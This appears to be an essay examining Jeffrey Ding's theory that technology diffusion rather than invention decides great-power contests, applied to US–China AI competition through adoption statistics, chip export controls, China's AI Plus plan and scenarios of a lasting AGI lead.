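| Contest | Industries the rival account credits | Technology Ding credits |
|---|---|---|
| Britain against France and the Netherlands, about 1780–1840 | Cotton textiles | Machinery made of iron |
| United States against Germany and Britain, 1870–1914 | Chemicals, electricity | Machine tools and interchangeable parts |
| United States against Japan, about 1960–2000 | Consumer electronics, semiconductor components | Computers |

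### Britain, Germany and Japan

Cotton was the spectacular new industry of eighteenth-century Britain, and the first large mills opened in the 1770s. But Britain's growth picked up only gradually, and mostly in the nineteenth century, which is later than we would expect if cotton had made it the leading economy. In *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), an earlier interview, Ding attributes this timing to the slow spread of iron machinery through the whole economy. France also produced many of the major inventions. Britain's advantage was that it had more mechanics and machinists who understood applied mechanics.

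Between 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain in productivity as well as size. Under the rival account, Germany would have had the advantage, because it led the world in chemicals and trained many of America's best chemists. Ding instead credits American machine tools, which let factories make interchangeable parts, a method that spread to sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. America's land-grant universities, which the states founded with federal help, trained mechanical engineers all over the country, even though the United States did not have the best research centres.

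Electric motors sharply raised productivity in American factories only in the 1920s, too late to explain an American lead by 1914. This timing fits Ding's claim that general-purpose technologies are slow to raise productivity, but it also means that electricity, the technology people most often compare with AI, did little to create that lead.

The two accounts disagree most plainly about Japan. By the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Henry Kissinger warned that it would eventually turn its economic strength into military power. Japanese productivity rose from about 30 per cent of the American level to within 5 or 10 per cent of it, depending on the interview, then stalled in the 1990s.

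Ding attributes this to computers spreading slowly through the rest of the Japanese economy, especially services. Japan built excellent software departments at a few universities, and the education ministry tried to control their curriculum. American universities set their own courses and trained far more software engineers, many of them immigrants.

### How much three cases can prove

Three contests are very few for a general theory about great powers, and many factors were at work in each. Ding grants that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to Japan's trouble. Japan also had about half as many people as the United States, so even if computerisation had raised its productivity to the American level, its economy would have been only about half as large, and it might still not have become the leading power.

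Ding's theory also leaves some freedom in choosing which technology to credit. In The New Bazaar's interview, he names the steam engine, electricity and the computer as the three usual examples of general-purpose technologies, and says they often correspond to the three industrial revolutions. But his own account of the first two revolutions relies mainly on iron machinery and interchangeable parts. He has good reasons for this, since electricity came too late to explain the second. Still, an observer in 1890 could hardly have known which technology to watch, and a theory is easier to fit to the facts when the technology is chosen afterwards.

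This is less of a problem for AI, which most people already treat as a general-purpose technology. Ding notes that patents citing machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of fields than those citing biotechnology patents. He also recommends humility, because people said similar things about nanotechnology twenty-five years ago.

Invention and diffusion usually go together. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) acknowledges that the country that pioneers a method has a head start in spreading it, and that other countries find the unwritten know-how difficult to copy. When one country leads in both, we cannot tell from history which mattered more.

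Some evidence comes from outside the three contests. One estimate cited in the testimony attributes 93 per cent of productivity growth in rich countries to knowledge that originated abroad. Another study found that research spending and patents predicted later productivity less well than activities that spread information about new products and methods. The book also compares how quickly a larger set of countries computerised, so the theory's claim about skills has broader support than its claim about great powers.

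### Whether China invents better than it adopts

Ding applies the theory to China by dividing the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a yearly comparison of countries, into two groups. One measures invention, for example by the quality of a country's top three universities. The other measures the capacity to spread technology, for example by links between businesses and universities. In the 2020 index, China's average rank was 13.8 for invention and 47.2 for diffusion, compared with 11.9 and 26.9 for the United States.

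China's two averages are about 33 places apart and America's are 15 places apart, so some of China's gap probably comes from the choice of indicators. That leaves a Chinese deficit of about 18 places to explain.

Ding (2024), in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, reports that over 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. Most firms would get AI through cloud services. By 2020 fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized businesses had started projects to improve their operations with data-based predictions. Internet censorship and rules on where firms may store data made foreign cloud services harder to use, and large state-owned companies hesitated to give their data to any cloud provider. Some technologies, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail, have spread very quickly in China, but Ding considers these exceptions.

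Most of his figures date from 2013 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released. One of his judgements is also out of date. In 2023 he and two co-authors wrote that Chinese language models trailed their foreign competitors by "years, not months", but three years later two leading Chinese models trailed by only four to seven months on most of AISI's cybersecurity tests.

This error weakens Ding's advice to the Senate, which was partly that Americans could keep calm because their lead in capability should last. It does not weaken the theory, because if Chinese laboratories can follow American ones within months, the two economies have nearly the same technology, and how widely each uses it should matter more.

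### China's AI Plus plan

China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The AI Plus plan, which the State Council published in August 2025, is mostly about using AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035, AI is supposed to have changed the economy and society as a whole.

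The plan does not define the penetration rate, so a phone with a built-in AI assistant could count as a smart device even if its owner never opens the assistant. Officials could then meet the target through ordinary phone sales, without any firm changing how it works.

If the rate means the share of people who use generative AI, estimates of progress differ by source. The government's China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population, and 602 million in December, or 42.8 per cent. The share rose by about one percentage point a month, close to the pace needed to pass 70 per cent by the end of 2027.

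Microsoft's data are very different. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that 15.4 per cent of working-age people in China used AI in the first half of 2025. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* gives 16.4 per cent for the first quarter of 2026. At that rate of growth, China would fall far short of its target.

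The official count is nearly four times Microsoft's, which works out to roughly 160 million people. Microsoft starts from usage data on Windows devices and adjusts for devices it can't see, a method that probably works poorly in China, where people go online mainly by phone. It counts visits to 19 AI tools, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen but not Doubao, a very popular chatbot from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. Microsoft's figure is therefore probably much too low. The official figure may be too high, because the government has a target to meet and so has a reason to count generously.

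Neither source shows how many Chinese firms have reorganised their work, which is what Ding's theory is about.

### American policy since July 2025

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a month before AI Plus. It describes AI as a race that the United States has to win, and much of it is about increasing the supply of AI through faster permits for data centres, more electricity and fewer rules for developers. It also encourages open-weight models and the export of complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries.

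The Action Plan also aims to speed up adoption. It identifies slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, as a bottleneck to benefiting from AI, and proposes more training for workers and places where firms can test AI under relaxed rules. This is a change from the attitude Ding criticised in 2023. He had found that the Senate committee's 2022 report on protecting American innovation used the words "innovation" or "crown jewels" more than ten times and never mentioned "diffusion" or "adoption".

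The government's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", fits the frontier view better than the diffusion view, but a new name alone does not change what the government funds.

The chip controls are the part of American policy that most clearly follows the frontier view. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, on the theory that a laboratory without such chips cannot train the most capable models. In 2023 Ding and a colleague identified the chips used for 20 Chinese language models. Seventeen of the models used chips from the American company Nvidia, and three used Chinese chips.

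US rules on selling AI chips to China have changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it reversed the decision. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200 if the government received a quarter of the revenue, and new rules in January 2026 allowed such sales case by case. Allowing these sales is hard to reconcile with a belief that a lead of a few months in AI will determine which country dominates this century. It makes more sense if the aim is to earn money and keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware.

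The controls also affect diffusion, because firms need chips to run models as well as to train them. If China were short of chips, it would have to choose between training the next DeepSeek model and serving the current one to the hundreds of millions of people AI Plus is meant to reach. This may partly explain Chinese interest in cheap, efficient models.

### How the two countries compare

The United States has the most capable models, but Chinese models are only months behind. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In October 2025 it had estimated a lag of about three months for open-weight models from all countries. The two figures differ partly because American companies such as Meta published some of the best open-weight models in earlier years. AISI's figure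 for cybersecurity is within the range for Chinese models.

These lags are based on benchmark scores. A model that matches the best model from last spring on a test may still be less reliable on long tasks, as DeepSeek V4-Pro was in AISI's simulated attack. However, most of what AI can do in an economy does not require the newest model, and open-weight models are often much cheaper to run.

Microsoft's estimates are the widest comparison of AI adoption available. The table uses its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), as well as the two Chinese figures above. The second-quarter results come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) and Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption*. Each number is the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI tool at least once in the period.

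| Country | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4 | 64.0 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 58.6 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| South Korea | 25.9 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| United States | 26.3 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| China | 15.4 | – | 16.4 | – |
| World | 15.1 | 16.3 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

(IT之家 gives the Emirates 70.1 per cent in the second quarter too, probably by repeating the earlier figure.)

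The United States builds the leading models but ranked only 21st in using them in both quarters of 2026, behind Spain and New Zealand in the first. Anthropic's data for its own product also show high use in small, rich countries. Appel and colleagues found that in August 2025 Israel's share of Claude use was seven times its share of working-age people. Singapore's was 4.6 times, Australia's 4.1 times and India's 0.27 times. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so this index cannot be used to compare China with the United States.

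### How much depends on the kind of jobs people have

A country with many office workers has more uses for a chatbot than one with many farmers. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, tried to measure this for 141 countries. They took published estimates of each occupation's exposure, which is roughly how much of its work current AI could speed up, and weighted them by the number of people who do it:

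national exposure = sum over all occupations of (share of workers × exposure of the occupation)

Office and knowledge work makes up 61 per cent of employment in the United States and 14 per cent in India. If such work had an AI exposure of 0.40 and all other work 0.15, average exposure would be about 0.303 in the United States (0.61 × 0.40 + 0.39 × 0.15) and 0.185 in India. In Microsoft's data, the share of people using AI is about 20 percentage points higher in countries with 0.10 more exposure. At that rate, the difference in job mix alone would imply a gap of about 24 points between the two countries.

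The share of white-collar workers explains 91 per cent of the variation in exposure between countries. Exposure explains 61 per cent of the variation in Microsoft's adoption rates and 77 per cent of the variation in Claude use. But it adds almost no explanatory power beyond a country's income and share of white-collar workers, so the detailed scores for each occupation add little. The study also gives an occupation the same score in every country, although a bookkeeper in Lagos may work quite differently from one in London.

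Murugan and colleagues had no suitable employment data for China, but their result still weakens the inference from low Chinese adoption to poor Chinese institutions. China has lower incomes than the United States and a far larger share of its people work on farms and in factories, so it would be expected to use less AI whatever its universities and officials did. The same objection applies to Ding's average ranks, which do not adjust for income. Properly supporting his claim would require showing that China adopts less AI than other countries with similar jobs and incomes.

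The United States is the odder case by this standard, because it is richer than nearly all the countries above it in Microsoft's ranking. Low trust in AI may be one reason for its position. In the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, which Microsoft cites, only 32 per cent of Americans trusted AI, compared with about 67 per cent of people in the United Arab Emirates.

### If the first country to reach strong AGI keeps its lead

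These rankings would matter little if the first country to build strong AGI gained a lead that no other could close. Several *AI 2027* authors had median forecasts between 2030 and 2035 for such a system. If it arrived then, the contest would be over before most of the engineers trained under a government's forty-year diffusion plan reached mid-career.

Ding answered in 2024 that AI systems might well speed up AI research, but people would still have to monitor and deploy the results, and organisations would still have to adapt. This assumes much of what is in dispute, because strong AGI could by definition do the monitoring and help organisations adapt. A precedent from machines that needed human operators is therefore weak evidence here.

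The argument for a decisive lead assumes both that advanced AI arrives early and that rivals cannot catch up in time. A follower that stays six months behind still reaches every capability the leader does. The leader may be far stronger during those six months, especially if AI systems are speeding up AI research, but its lead is decisive only if it does something in that time that the follower cannot later undo. So far, spying, published methods and open-weight releases have kept the gap short. A shortage of chips could lengthen it, because a country with more chips could run more automated AI researchers. On this view, export controls would be most useful when AI research became automated, and selling the H200 to China would be a mistake.

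The leader also has to convert capability into power quickly. It might do so in computer security, since an attack needs no one's consent, but weapons and factories take longer. Ding's theory is less useful here than usual. He told the Senate that it concerns economic growth, and that it may be right to put invention first when assessing military power. But he added that a military can be the first to field an advanced system and still fail to spread it through its own branches.

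Finally, the lead has to last. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use those years to secure permanent control over the Soviet Union. It may have had too few bombs to do so, and it was certainly reluctant. Strong AGI differs because it could help build its successor and perhaps sabotage a rival's. But a government that had it would face the same reluctance among its officials and allies.

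Someone who thought each of these four conditions was 60 per cent likely, and independent of the others, would put the chance of a lasting lead at about 13 per cent. That estimate should be higher, because the conditions are probably not independent: very fast progress would make all four more likely. Given the stakes, even a 13 per cent chance would justify a lot of preparation, but it wouldn't justify neglecting the 87 per cent chance that no lead lasts.

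### Training or use, research or skills

A government with a limited number of chips can use them to train new models or to run existing ones. If it trains a national model that falls a year short of the frontier, it will have spent a lot of money on something it could soon have downloaded. Training makes more sense for a country that can reach the frontier, or one that needs a model for secret work or for a neglected language. For most others, the chips would do more good if they went to people who currently have none. Ding criticised American plans for a national research cloud because the discussion had focused on elite universities and overlooked ordinary ones and small businesses.

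He would similarly spend money on skills. His proposals include AI courses at community colleges, vouchers that help small companies learn from leading ones, and advisers who visit firms to help them adopt new techniques. These programs are cheap by the standards of AI spending, and fairly safe because trained people remain useful if progress slows.

In Ding's account, engineers mattered because somebody had to work out how to fit a machine to a trade. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI itself might take over this role and so speed up its own diffusion. Engineers might then be less useful, since an office that can ask an AI agent to connect its systems may need only someone who understands the office. Ding accepts that creativity and clear communication may turn out to matter as much as engineering. A sensible programme would therefore teach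 people to use AI in their own occupation rather than rely entirely on a new AI degree like the one China introduced in 2018.

Research funding yields little for most firms in the short run, but it keeps a country close enough to the frontier to understand what others are building. A country that expected automated AI research within a few years would spend far more on research and chips.

### Secrecy, release and regulation

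China has an incentive to give away open-weight models, because foreign firms that build on them may later buy Chinese chips and cloud services. According to Microsoft, DeepSeek had a market share of 89 per cent in China at the end of 2025, 56 per cent in Belarus and 43 per cent in Russia. Africans used it an estimated two to four times as much as people elsewhere. It was free and required no credit card, and Huawei promoted it through partnerships with telecoms companies. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, so it has a reason to describe DeepSeek's spread as a geopolitical threat.

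On the frontier view, releasing a model is harmful because it irreversibly gives rivals every improvement. Supporters of diffusion worry more about secrecy, because developers learn less from users and customers may switch to a slightly weaker model that they can keep. A government could reasonably restrict a few dangerous capabilities for security and still want most models to spread, but this is difficult when one general model has both the dangerous capabilities and the ones the government wants to spread.

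Regulators face a similar choice between rules for AI developers and rules for organisations that use AI. Rules for developers apply to only a handful of companies and can take effect before a model is released, but they can also slow everyone who depends on those companies. China's draft rules of April 2023 would have required developers to verify the truth of their training data, which is hardly possible for a model trained on much of the internet. The government later relaxed the rules. Rules for organisations that use AI, such as a right to appeal against automated decisions or a requirement that each hospital test its medical software, address specific harms more directly, but thousands of organisations have to follow them.

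Opponents of American regulation often say that it would let China pull ahead. Ding told the Senate in 2023 that this claim did not "hold water". He assumed that China was years behind, and the claim deserves more attention when the gap is months. But it applies mainly to rules that slow the training of frontier models. A rule about how a benefits office uses software does not slow that training, and it might help adoption if it leads people to trust AI more.

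### Countries without a frontier laboratory

If most productivity growth comes from ideas that originated abroad, a country can gain a great deal from AI without building a leading model. South Korea had the largest recent rise in AI use among the countries in the table. Microsoft credits government policy, a craze for cartoon-style pictures made with ChatGPT, and better performance in Korean by AI models. On the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100.

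The Korean case supports both views. Adoption rose when an American company made its models good enough in Korean. But other countries had access to the same models, and South Korea also created a national AI committee and planned more AI teaching in schools. Nobody has separated the effects of these policies from the effect of better models.

The Emirates started earlier, appointing a minister for AI in 2017 and using AI in public services for years before ChatGPT. Microsoft attributes the country's first place to this early start. That may be right, but the Emirates is also small and rich, and a single visit to a chatbot counts as use. In Ireland, which ranked third in the second quarter of 2026, 63 per cent of workers told Microsoft that they used AI at work, but only 40 per cent said they had received enough training or guidance, so many may be teaching themselves.

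Poorer countries face more basic obstacles. In what Microsoft calls the Global South, about 66 per cent of people have internet access and 48 per cent have basic digital skills. A government there would probably gain more from making internet access cheaper and teaching digital skills than from building a national model, at least until most people can use one.

Depending on foreign models is risky because a supplier can raise the price, leave the market or restrict its best model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Running an open-weight model on local computers partly reduces this risk, since nobody can withdraw it. A lag of some months behind the best models matters little to most firms, but it would matter more to a ministry responsible for defence or computer security.

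AI can also affect a country that makes little use of it. Murugan and colleagues point out that Tajikistan received remittances equal to 47.9 per cent of its output in 2024, mostly from Russia, where jobs are considerably more exposed to AI. In Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, remittances are about a quarter of output, and more than 80 per cent of them come from the United States. If AI reduced demand for migrant labour there, families in Central America would lose income whatever their own governments had done about AI. Many migrants do building, cleaning or farm work that current AI hardly affects, so national averages of job exposure may overstate the danger for now.
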